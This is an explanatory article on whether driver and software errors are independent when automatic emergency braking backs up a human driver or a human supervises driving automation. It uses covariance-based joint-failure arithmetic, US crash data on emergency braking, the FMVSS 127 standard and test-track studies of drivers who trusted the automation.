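# Error independence when software backs up human drivers and when human drivers back up software

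## Two ways to pair a driver with software, and what independent errors mean

Many new cars have software that can brake, steer or accelerate without the driver's help, and carmakers pair it with a human driver in two ways. In the first, the person drives and the software intervenes only when a crash is imminent. Software in this role is a *software backstop*. A familiar example is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. In the second, called *supervised automation*, the software steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches while a person, the *human supervisor*, remains responsible for watching the road and must step in when the software errs.

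Engineers place such systems on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, takes the names of the levels from a 2019 white paper by eleven automotive and automated-driving companies: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). A car with AEB alone stays at Level 0, since a brief emergency intervention does not count as driving. Supervised automation is Level 2. At Level 3, the software also monitors the road under certain conditions, and the person has to help when it issues an alert. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody needs to stand ready, though a Level 4 car can drive itself only within set limits. Prototypes of cars above Level 2 often carry a human supervisor during road tests, so how well people supervise matters for them too.

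Both arrangements put two layers between a hazard and a crash. A *joint failure* occurs when both layers fail on the same hazard, so that a crash follows. *Error independence* means that one layer's failure does not change the probability that the other fails. The argument for having software back up a human driver is that the software adds a roughly independent layer of safety, whereas a human who supervises software loses independence because they stop paying attention and tend to miss what the software misses.

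### A stopped car ahead

Take a car travelling at 110 km/h towards a stationary car in its lane.

With a software backstop, the driver acts first. A driver who is looking at the road lifts off the accelerator and brakes well before anything becomes urgent. If the driver does nothing, the software still has to wait, because a system that stepped in early would keep braking for people who were about to brake anyway. It therefore acts in the last moments. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, enabled emergency braking two seconds before impact in a simulation where the car could reach 50 km/h. They based the interval on that top speed, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance. (The driver in their simulation was a neural network, but a backstop behind a person faces the same squeeze.)

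Two seconds is more than enough time to stop at 50 km/h. The car covers about 28 metres in that time, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it in about 14. At 110 km/h the car covers 61 metres in two seconds but needs 67 to stop, so it would hit the stationary car at roughly 30 km/h even if the brakes took hold instantly. Whether the second layer worked is therefore partly a matter of degree, which the mathematics below does not account for.

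With a human supervisor, the software is meant to act first, and the person has to notice when it hasn't. Suppose the software normally slows the car gently, at 3 metres per second squared. From 110 km/h it would start braking about 156 metres out. Until the car passes that point, the supervisor can't tell from its behaviour that anything is wrong. The supervisor has to start braking hard by 67 metres. That leaves 2.9 seconds to realise that the car is not slowing, conclude that it is not going to, and get a foot onto the pedal. At 50 km/h the same calculation leaves 1.3 seconds. A wary supervisor can gain time by braking early, but that means overriding software that would often have coped.

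So the second layer has little time either way. AEB sensors are already measuring the gap when that time starts, but a person may first have to turn their attention from a phone or a daydream.

### The five premises

The case for preferring the software backstop rests on five premises, and each of them could be false.

1. A person who keeps driving keeps attending. Holding a lane and a safe gap takes constant small corrections, and nobody can make them for long without looking at the road.
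2. Software fails for different reasons than people do. Drivers text, doze off and misjudge speeds, while software misclassifies an image or discards a radar return.
3. A backstop that rarely acts gives the driver little to rely on. Someone who has hardly ever felt AEB engage has had no chance to form the habit of leaving the braking to it.
4. A supervisor's attention falls as the software improves. Every uneventful hour makes watching seem more like wasted effort.
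5. Supervisors tend to miss what the software misses.

Premise 1 holds only as a comparison, since many people look at their phones while driving by hand. Premise 3 has a gap, because a driver can rely on AEB without ever having felt it engage. Reading in a brochure that the car brakes by itself could be enough to make someone follow the car in front more closely.

Premise 4 has a basis in work on other machines. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled radiologists who read breast X-rays with a program that marks suspicious features. They warned that readers might unconsciously become less attentive if the program became more dependable. They added that this might not happen, because cancers are rare among screened patients and the program seldom misses one, so readers may never see enough misses to notice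 that the miss rate has dropped. The same reasoning suggests that, past some point, a supervising driver cannot tell good software from very good software, so further improvement makes the pair safer without making the driver less attentive.

On premise 5, *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes an operator who fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. This is usually called *overreliance*, which means trusting a system enough to stop checking it adequately. Alberdi and colleagues caution that the word may misdescribe the causes and so lead to remedies that don't work. That seems right for driving, because a supervisor who misses a stopped car when nothing prompted them to look at the road may never have decided to trust the software.

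### The mathematics of joint failure

Multiplying two layers' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail if the layers fail independently, but the result can be badly off if they don't. Chemical engineers routinely multiply this way in layer-of-protection analysis, which Wen applies to people working alongside control systems. They multiply the frequency of an initial failure by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed. Typical probabilities are 0.01 for a control loop and 0.1 for an operator responding to alarms, which multiply to 0.001.

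To see by how much, write $x$ for a driving situation, such as a stopped car on a dry road at noon, or a stopped car without lights at night. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the human fails in situation $x$, and $s(x)$ the chance that the software does. Assume for now that within any single situation the two fail independently, so that both fail with probability $h(x)\,s(x)$. Averaging over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

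$$P(\text{joint failure}) = E[h \cdot s] = E[h]\cdot E[s] + \mathrm{Cov}(h,s).$$

$E$ stands for that weighted average. The first term on the right is the product of the averages of $h$ and $s$. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(h,s)$, is positive when situations that are hard for the human also tend to be hard for the software.

The formula comes from research on software diversity, in which separate teams write programs for the same job in the hope that the programs won't share faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the two models behind it in *Modelling software design diversity*. Eckhardt and Lee considered teams that work separately but in the same way, so that a given input is equally difficult for every team. The correction term is then the variance of difficulty across inputs, which cannot be negative. Littlewood and Miller allowed the teams to use different methods, each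 with its own pattern of difficulty, and the correction term became a covariance. Strigini and colleagues later applied the covariance form to a person paired with a machine.

The two layers can fail independently in each situation and still fail together more often overall than the product of their failure rates. When the situation is unknown, one layer's failure is evidence that the situation is hard, so the other layer is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case of five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplying that probability by itself gives 0.0000336 for a pair failing together, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

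The next example is closer to driving. Its numbers are invented, and far higher than real rates, to keep the arithmetic readable. In this example, ninety per cent of situations are easy and ten per cent are hard.

| | Easy (90%) | Hard (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human misses | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Software misses | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Both miss | 0.0005 | 0.0605 | 0.0065 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The true probability of joint failure is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0605 = 0.0065, more than three times as high, and the difference of 0.0045 is the covariance. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of situation in which both layers are more likely to fail. Here it is the hard tenth of situations, where about 93% of the joint failures, and therefore of the crashes, occur.

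The joint failure rate depends on where the software fails as well as how often. If the software missed 0.11 of the easy situations and 0.01 of the hard ones, its average miss rate would still be 0.10, but the joint failure rate would drop to 0.0011, which is lower than if the errors were independent. Littlewood and Miller found one negative correlation of this kind in data from an experiment with deliberately seeded faults, but Littlewood and colleagues called that case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

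The formula also puts premise 2, that software fails for different reasons than people do, in a checkable form. Failing for different reasons does not guarantee independent errors. Darkness, glare and heavy rain impair human eyes and cameras through quite different mechanisms, but the covariance is still positive. Designers of error-checking software have made this mistake before. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) discuss an influential claim that a simple checker should share few errors with the program it checks because the two do essentially different things. They point out that the same kind of informal reasoning had already proved misleading for separately written programs.

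The two layers' errors would be independent if one layer's chance of failing were the same in every situation. If the human in the example missed 0.02 of easy situations and 0.02 of hard ones, the covariance would be zero and the joint failure rate would be 0.002. A driver who glances at a phone at random moments comes fairly close to this. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for crashes that begin with a lapse of attention, and least plausible for crashes where the hazard was hard to see.

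A second layer can still help when its errors depend on the first layer's. In the example, the human alone would crash at a rate of 0.02, and adding mediocre software with a bad shared blind spot cuts that by two thirds. Experiments on diverse software also show gains, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, put at one or two orders of magnitude on average, usually well short of what independence would predict. They recommend diversity for autonomous vehicles but advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent.

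### Coverage, and swapping the layers

Engineers usually express the value of a second layer as its *coverage*, the share of crashes it prevents out of those the first layer would have caused. Terrosi and colleagues compute coverage for driving by dividing the crashes avoided by the crashes that would have happened without the safety system. In the example, a driver crashes at a rate of 0.02 without help and 0.0065 with the software backstop, so the backstop's coverage is 67.5%.

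That is well below the 90% one might expect from software that misses a tenth of situations. The 90% figure describes ordinary situations, while coverage is measured only over those in which the driver has already failed, and more than half of those are hard. Coverage therefore always depends on the driver as well as the backstop. Popov and Strigini write that one cannot define the coverage of a checker without assuming something about what it checks. An AEB system that prevents two thirds of the crashes human drivers would cause might, with the same code, prevent a quite different share of those an automated driver would cause.

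If the software drives and the person supervises instead, joint failure is still 0.0065 as long as $h(x)$ and $s(x)$ stay the same, because $h \cdot s$ equals $s \cdot h$. The human supervisor now prevents 93.5% of the software's would-be crashes. Just as many crashes get through as before, and the coverage figure changes only because there are more mistakes to catch.

Because of this symmetry, if error patterns are fixed, the covariance between human and software errors is the same in both designs. The errors themselves therefore cannot be nearly independent when software backs up the human but strongly correlated when the human supervises the software. This is why premises 2 and 5 look contradictory. Both can hold only if supervising changes which hazards people miss. Any advantage for either design has to come from how the human or the software behaves in its role.

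### What the role changes

Suppose that supervising multiplies the human's misses by five, to 0.05 in easy situations and 0.55 in hard ones. Joint failure also rises fivefold, to 0.0325. That is worse than both the software backstop (0.0065) and the same person driving without software (0.02). Coverage is 67.5% for both designs even though the crash rate is five times higher with the human backstop, so coverage is a poor way to rank them.

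The factor of five is made up, so the break-even point is more informative. In this example, supervised automation beats unaided driving as long as supervising multiplies the person's misses by less than about 3.1. Likewise, if knowing they had AEB made drivers more than about 3.1 times as likely to miss a hazard, they would be better off without it. Under premises 1 and 3, this multiplier stays close to one for people who keep driving, while under premise 4 it is large for people who supervise, and it grows. If the software's failure rate halves while the multiplier goes from 2.5 to 5, the joint failure rate stays the same.

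The software's error rate can also depend on its role, and this favours supervision. An emergency system that brakes hard for no reason can get the car hit from behind, a risk Terrosi and colleagues note but leave out of their simulation. A designer may therefore set AEB not to brake in doubtful cases where software that drives all the time would ease off the accelerator. If that setting raised the software's misses by half, joint failure with the backstop would rise from 0.0065 to about 0.0098.

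Independence now fails in two ways in the example. Multiplying the human's miss rate in ordinary driving by the software's miss rate on its own would predict 0.002 for supervised automation, but the true figure is about sixteen times that. A factor of five comes from the software changing the human's behaviour, since the human misses more often when supervising than when driving. The remaining factor of 3.25 comes from shared difficulty, and it would persist even if the human's misses were measured during supervision. Strictly speaking, only the shared difficulty is a statistical dependence, because the factor of five applies equally whether or not the software fails on that occasion, but both make the multiplied estimate too low.

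The software's failure on a particular hazard may also make the person more likely to miss that hazard, as when an operator waits for an alarm that never comes. The two failures are then no longer independent within each situation, and the quantity that matters becomes $E[s(x)\,h'(x)]$, where $h'(x)$ is the chance that the supervisor misses situation $x$ given that the software has just failed in it. Premise 5 requires this to be compatible with premise 2.

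Both shared difficulty and influence appear in medical data. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. In the largest, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with the help of a real AI tool. The published counts imply that the doctors' unaided judgments were wrong 23% of the time overall and 48% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong. They had not yet seen the AI's answer, so this rise is due entirely to shared difficulty. After they saw the AI's wrong answer, their error rate on those cases rose to 58%, and the additional ten percentage points are due to its influence.

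People and software do not always find the same cases hard, though. In a smaller study of spinal X-rays, also with a real AI system, the doctor and the AI were both wrong in 14 of 288 judgments. Independent errors would produce between 13 and 14 such cases on average.

Campagner and colleagues also report a "dominance trap". In four of the seven studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors' final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, which would support premise 4. But the counts don't fit that explanation well. In those four studies, doctors who were right at first gave way to a wrong AI only 9 to 16% of the time. They lost far more accuracy by sticking to their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Unlike a supervisor in a car, every doctor had to commit to a diagnosis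 before seeing the AI's, so the studies could not detect the decline in attention that premise 4 describes.

Without that first unaided judgment, shared difficulty and influence are very hard to tell apart. Strigini and colleagues give an illustrative case in which readers miss 90% of the difficult cancers that the program failed to mark and 40% of those it marked. The missing marks could have misled the readers, but the same gap could appear with no influence at all if the "difficult" group contains some cancers that nearly everyone misses, including the program, and others that nearly everyone finds. Crash records have the same ambiguity. When a car's software and its supervisor both fail to respond to a dark vehicle stopped at night, the supervisor may have stopped looking, or may have been looking and found it as hard to see as the software did. To separate the two explanations, researchers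 need to compare how often people miss the same hazard when they drive and when they supervise.

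## Automatic emergency braking behind a human driver

AEB has more field data than any other software backstop. US crash records suggest that it roughly halves how often drivers hit the car ahead. The same records give reasons to doubt that its errors are independent of the driver's, though that is harder to determine.

### From sensor to brake

An AEB system usually uses a camera behind the windscreen, a radar at the front of the car, or both. Cameras are better at identifying objects, and radar is better at measuring how far away they are and how fast the gap is closing. Software combines the readings, tracks each object and works out whether it is in the car's path.

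For each object in the path, the software estimates the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 110 km/h, 61 metres from a stationary car, so its time to collision is two seconds. If the car ahead were moving at a steady 80 km/h, the closing speed would be only 30 km/h and the same gap would give more than seven seconds.

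As the time to collision shrinks, the system usually goes through several stages. It starts with a sound or a flashing light, called forward collision warning, which may be enough to make the driver brake. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the system then adds force if the driver is braking too weakly, and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. In many cars the driver can cancel the braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator hard, because either suggests that the driver has seen the hazard and has another plan. (It may also mean that a panicking driver has hit the wrong pedal.)

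### Why it waits, and what waiting costs

A car closing on an obstacle at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $a$ needs a time to collision of at least $v/2a$ to stop before hitting it. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the minimum is 1.0 second at 50 km/h and 2.2 seconds at 110 km/h. Swerving two metres sideways, with a lateral acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed.

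Below about 45 km/h, then, the software can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve, and still stop the car in time. At 110 km/h it would have to start braking 1.3 seconds before that point, when it can hardly tell a driver who is about to change lanes from one who is asleep. Real drivers swerve sooner and more gently than this, but the problem still gets worse with speed.

If the software acted early, it would also act often. Suppose drivers handle 9,999 of every 10,000 close approaches themselves (an invented number, though the true share must be very high). Software that braked hard in all 10,000 would brake needlessly 9,999 times for each crash it prevented, and owners would switch it off.

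Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes only when little time is left and the software has detected a real object with high confidence. As a result, some crashes still happen at high speed, and a hazard the software cannot identify may get no braking at all. A stationary car is a difficult case for radar because most stationary objects that reflect radar near a road, such as signs, bridges and barriers, are harmless. In two fatal crashes in 2024, AEB failed to stop cars from hitting stationary vehicles at night.

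### What the crash records show

Most of the field evidence here comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which eleven carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the partnership and analyzes the data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles sold in the United States for the PARTS paper *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match these records with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023. It found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, 2.1 million of them in the types of crash the study examined.

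The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they could not calculate crashes per kilometre. As a stand-in for distance, they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. AEB should keep a car from running into the one ahead, but it should have little effect on whether the car is hit from behind. A car's chance of being hit from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much time it spends in traffic.

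| | Ran into the car ahead | Got hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for cars with AEB, but those cars are also newer, and they may have different drivers and be driven in different places than cars without it. After PARTS adjusted for the driver's age and gender, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, type of road, speed limit, model year and several other factors, the reduction was 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

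That narrow interval accounts only for chance variation, not for flaws in the stand-in. For example, AEB might brake abruptly and make cars more likely to be hit from behind. If it raised that risk by 5%, the true reduction would be about 46%. PARTS acknowledges that the stand-in is imperfect, but the error would have to be very large to eliminate the benefit.

Every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, so the 49% measures their combined effect. In some of the prevented crashes, the driver presumably heard the warning, looked up and braked. The software prevented those crashes by correcting the first layer, the driver, before the second layer, automatic braking, had to act.

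As AEB improved, the reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. The later figure depends on an extrapolation, because almost all recent cars have AEB, leaving few to compare them with. PARTS measured how crash patterns changed with model year among cars without AEB up to 2019, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it. AEB also worked better in lighter vehicles, and the study found no statistically significant reduction in heavy-duty pickups.

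The results for people outside cars are much weaker. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles (confidence interval 3% to 14%). Before adjustment, the reduction was 26%. The adjustments removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit, so the 9% estimate depends heavily on whether they were correct. Some of the systems may not have been designed to detect cyclists, which would also lower the estimate.

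### Injuries

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) reanalysed the same dataset by how badly anyone in the crash was hurt, as judged by the police.

| Severity | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes with AEB | Reduction in pedestrian and cyclist crashes with pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% | 8.5% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 7.9% |
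| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 10.0% |

(For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because many others go unreported.)

Chance could easily explain the differences in the pedestrian column, but not those in the AEB column. The rise from 49% to 55% makes sense because if AEB slows a car enough that nobody gets hurt, the crash still counts as a crash but drops out of the injury rows. The 55% therefore includes both crashes that AEB prevented and crashes it made milder, and PARTS cannot separate the two.

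The drop to 42% for the worst crashes is more worrying. PARTS suggests that these often involve high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances that AEB was not designed for. The stopping distances above are consistent with this. Crashes with a death or serious injury made up less than 1% of the front-to-rear crashes, so the overall figure of 49% mostly reflects minor ones.

### Turning 49% into coverage

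Reading the 49% as coverage, the share of would-be crashes that the backstop prevents, assumes that drivers with AEB would have had as many crashes without it as comparable drivers in cars that lack it. Write $m$ for the ratio between those two numbers and $c$ for coverage. The study measured

$$m(1-c) = 0.51.$$

If $m$ is 1, coverage is 49%. If having AEB made drivers 10% more likely to get into a would-be crash, $m$ is 1.1 and coverage is about 54%. If careful people tend to buy cars with AEB, and $m$ is 0.9, coverage is 43%. PARTS adjusted for age, gender and type of vehicle, but had no direct measure of how people drive.

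The study also recorded only whether a car left the factory with AEB. Some owners switch it off, and the car's own emergency braking was off in Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018. If 5% of the cars with AEB had it switched off, coverage in the rest would be nearly 52%.

None of this matters much for judging whether AEB helps. People who knew they had AEB drove these cars for years, so the 49% reduction in rear-end crashes already includes the effect of any carelessness about such crashes that the system caused. AEB would still have cut rear-end crashes by about half even if premise 3, that a backstop which rarely acts gives drivers little to rely on, is false.

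### Why an average cannot show independence

A coverage of 49% is compatible with both independent and strongly dependent errors. For example, one AEB system might miss 51% of hazards in every situation, so that its errors are independent of the driver's. Another might miss 20% of hazards in easy situations and 82% in hard ones. If hard situations make up a tenth of driving but half of drivers' failures, the second system also misses 51% of the hazards that drivers fail to handle, and crash records would show a 49% reduction for both systems.

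Across all situations, though, the second system would miss only 26% of hazards. Crash records can't show that difference because they leave out hazards that drivers handled themselves.

Crash data can show whether AEB's coverage drops in situations that are hard for people. PARTS found that AEB was less effective in the dark (with or without street lighting), in bad weather, on roads that weren't dry, and on bends. Darkness, weather and wet roads still made a difference when PARTS looked only at crashes with moderate or worse injuries. People also see less in the dark and have more trouble stopping in the wet, so this is the pattern one would expect from a positive covariance.

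On a wet road, the driver and the software can both fail even if they use different sensors and both detect the obstacle, because they depend on the same tyres. If the best available braking falls from 7 to 4 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs to start braking 1.7 seconds before impact instead of 1.0. A driver who brakes at the usual point will brake too late, and so will software with a fixed threshold.

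PARTS examined each factor separately, so the apparent effect of rain may partly be due to wet roads. The apparent effect of darkness may partly be due to the people who drive at night, since drunk or exhausted drivers respond less well to warnings.

AEB was less effective on roads with lower speed limits, even though high speeds are harder for it. But a posted limit is a poor guide to how fast a car was going, and roads with lower limits have more junctions, where AEB also did worse. Among crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the speed limit made no detectable difference to AEB's effectiveness.

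The other awkward result is that the January study found no difference in AEB's effectiveness between drivers whom the police recorded as distracted and other drivers. Premise 2 suggests that software is most nearly independent of the driver when the driver's failure is a lapse of attention, so AEB should do especially well with distracted drivers. The police records may have hidden a difference, since few people volunteer that they were texting, and PARTS used a statistical criterion that tends to overlook small differences. Still, the study doesn't support premise 2 in the case where support should be easiest to find.

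### Pedestrians in the dark, and the federal standard

A person in dark clothes on an unlit road is probably the clearest example of something that is hard for both the driver and AEB to see. A car has lights or reflectors, but a pedestrian usually has neither, and an ordinary camera needs light just as the eye does. A thermal camera, which detects body heat, would fail under different conditions.

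Crash data do not yet show how bad this blind spot is. PARTS found no sign that pedestrian AEB worked differently in the dark, but it had only 4,168 pedestrian and cyclist crashes involving cars with the system. With an overall effect of just 9%, a sample that size could easily miss a large difference between day and night. Test results are more informative. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, reports that in preliminary tests model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

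The tests matter because of a US standard called FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise what it requires of new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds:

- They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead altogether at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- They must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).
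- They must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The darkness requirement applies to situations where improving the software helps most. In the earlier invented example, the software missed 5% of easy situations and 55% of hard ones. Making it perfect in easy situations would remove only 7% of joint failures, because drivers already handle nearly all of those situations. Lowering its miss rate in hard situations from 55% to 45% would remove 17% of joint failures.

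The speed requirement limits how long AEB can wait for the driver to act. To stop from 100 km/h, a car has to start braking hard about two seconds before impact, when the driver still has another second in which to swerve. Carmakers could meet the standard by making AEB brake earlier, but this risks more needless braking. NHTSA is now asking for data on that risk.

Most manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small-volume ones have until 1 September 2030. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years because it said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA makes a final decision. An industry group is also challenging the standard in court, though Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the case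 had been on hold since February 2025.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that doesn't accept the reason for the delay, finding it confounding when the government is also speeding up the arrival of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too. The objection has some force. If software can't reliably brake for a pedestrian at night as a backstop, there is reason to ask how well similar sensors would do without a human driver. But the comparison isn't exact, since an autonomous vehicle can carry more expensive sensors and slow down long before an emergency.

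### Do drivers lean on the backstop?

The standard warning about safety devices is that people offset their benefit by taking more risks. The best-known example is a study of Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* tested the hypothesis that the brakes would bring no lasting benefit because drivers would become less cautious. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis*, part of the fleet had anti-lock brakes and the rest had conventional ones, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes did not crash less often.

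AEB has done much better than anti-lock brakes did in Munich, at least against rear-end crashes. One likely reason is that anti-lock brakes are easier for drivers to exploit. They work whenever the driver brakes hard enough, so a taxi driver can learn how much later to brake and finish trips slightly sooner. AEB intervenes harshly, at the last moment, and perhaps never in the years that someone owns the car, so drivers can't easily use it to travel faster. This is premise 3, and the contrast with Munich fits it, but one comparison between different devices, drivers and decades can't establish it.

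The premise is weaker for the warning that comes with AEB. Warnings are far more common than emergency braking, so a driver has more chances to learn that the car will beep if something is wrong. The driver might then think it reasonable to look at a phone until it does. In driving simulators, people with collision warning have shown a few signs of riskier driving, but a short session can't show how people drive after a year of commuting with the system.

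PARTS offers indirect evidence on whether owners gradually come to rely on AEB. If they did, its measured effectiveness should fall over the years, but PARTS found no difference in effectiveness by crash year. This is only mildly reassuring, because later crashes involve more of the newer and better systems, which could mask a decline. Drivers who adapt within a few weeks of buying the car also would not produce a trend.

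The size of the effect also loosely limits how much more careless drivers can have become. If AEB had doubled the number of would-be rear-end crashes, it would have to prevent about 75% of them to produce the observed result, which is unlikely given its weaknesses at high speed and in the dark. An increase of 10 or 20% is quite possible, and the data could not rule it out.

The 49% figure covers only rear-end crashes, so it would miss any increase in other crashes caused by drivers relying on AEB. A driver who spends more time on the phone because the car can brake for itself may drift off the road or miss a red light, and AEB for rear-end crashes does little to prevent either. A better test of premise 3 would compare how often cars with AEB but no lane assistance run off the road with how often similar cars without AEB do.

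## Drivers supervising automation on a test track and on the road

A driver with AEB still has to drive, whereas someone supervising automation only has to watch. Long before cars could steer themselves, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave reasons to doubt that operators of industrial plants could do this well, and researchers who study drivers still build on its argument.

### Why reliable automation makes poor supervisors

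Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, and then ask people to catch the machine's mistakes. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Cars have the same problem, because an alarm that depends on the same camera and radar as the steering won't warn of any hazard those sensors miss.

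Giving operators something to do is not enough to keep them attentive. A classic method was to have them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

A supervisor who notices a fault also has to understand it. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The supervising driver in the earlier example had 2.9 seconds. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do. (She also warned that skills fade without practice, a concern that has since come up in colonoscopy.)

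Her argument doesn't fully carry over to driving. A gauge may sit still for hours, whereas the view through a windscreen keeps changing, so the half-hour limit may not apply. However, the supervisor has to catch the software's errors, which can be very rare.

### Drivers who crashed with their eyes on the object

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on how well 106 drivers supervised nearly faultless automation. After 30 minutes of uneventful supervised driving, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

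Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed video of those 76 drives. The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. A safety driver in the back seat simulated part of the automation.

The participants had plenty of warning that the system had limits. Sixteen received written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. The researchers told them to supervise continuously and gave examples of what they would have to handle themselves, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a dashboard reminder, which escalated if they ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

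The object first came into view at a crest, 206 metres and about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid it until it was about 60 metres away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in 3.1 seconds and needs 27 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 metres per second squared. Drivers therefore had about 1.7 seconds to start braking, or about 2.2 seconds to start a sharp swerve. Fifty-five drivers avoided the object, 49 of them without touching the brake.

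Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. The kind of object made little difference either, with 8 of 30 drivers hitting the inflatable car and 13 of 46 hitting the bag. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered.

What did separate the drivers was how much they said they had trusted the automation to handle the object.

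| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median first sign of surprise | 7.6 s before the object | 7.3 s before |
| Median time of putting hands on the wheel, if they were off | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Median start of steering | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |
| Hit the object | 21 | 0 |

(The other four drivers reported middling trust, and none of them crashed.)

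The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, so the trusting drivers as a group were no slower to notice something unusual, but they were slower to respond. In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on looming, the way an object seems to grow as a car approaches it. A person driving by hand brakes or steers when the object grows faster than expected. A supervisor who expects the car to brake also expects the growth to stop by itself, and so lets it continue longer before acting. Waiting was especially risky in this test because gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared would have needed 63 metres, slightly more than the drivers had when the object reappeared. Drivers who waited to see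 whether the car would slow down were using up the time they needed to steer.

The drivers were looking at the object, and some had their hands on the wheel, but they did not understand that they had to act. A *driver monitoring system*, a camera or sensor used to judge whether the driver is paying attention, could not have detected this failure of expectation in those last seconds, because it does not show in where drivers look or whether they hold the wheel.

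Earlier in the drive, a camera might still identify some of the drivers most likely to fail, even though it couldn't later tell that they were failing. During the preceding half hour, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Drivers who responded slowly to reminders also had a higher risk of crashing.

These drivers could see the hazard, which matters for error independence because shared difficulty is a poor explanation for a crash when the driver is looking straight at the object and others avoid it. Supervising seems to have caused at least some of the crashes, but it is hard to say how many because all 76 people were supervising, and nobody faced the same object while driving by hand.

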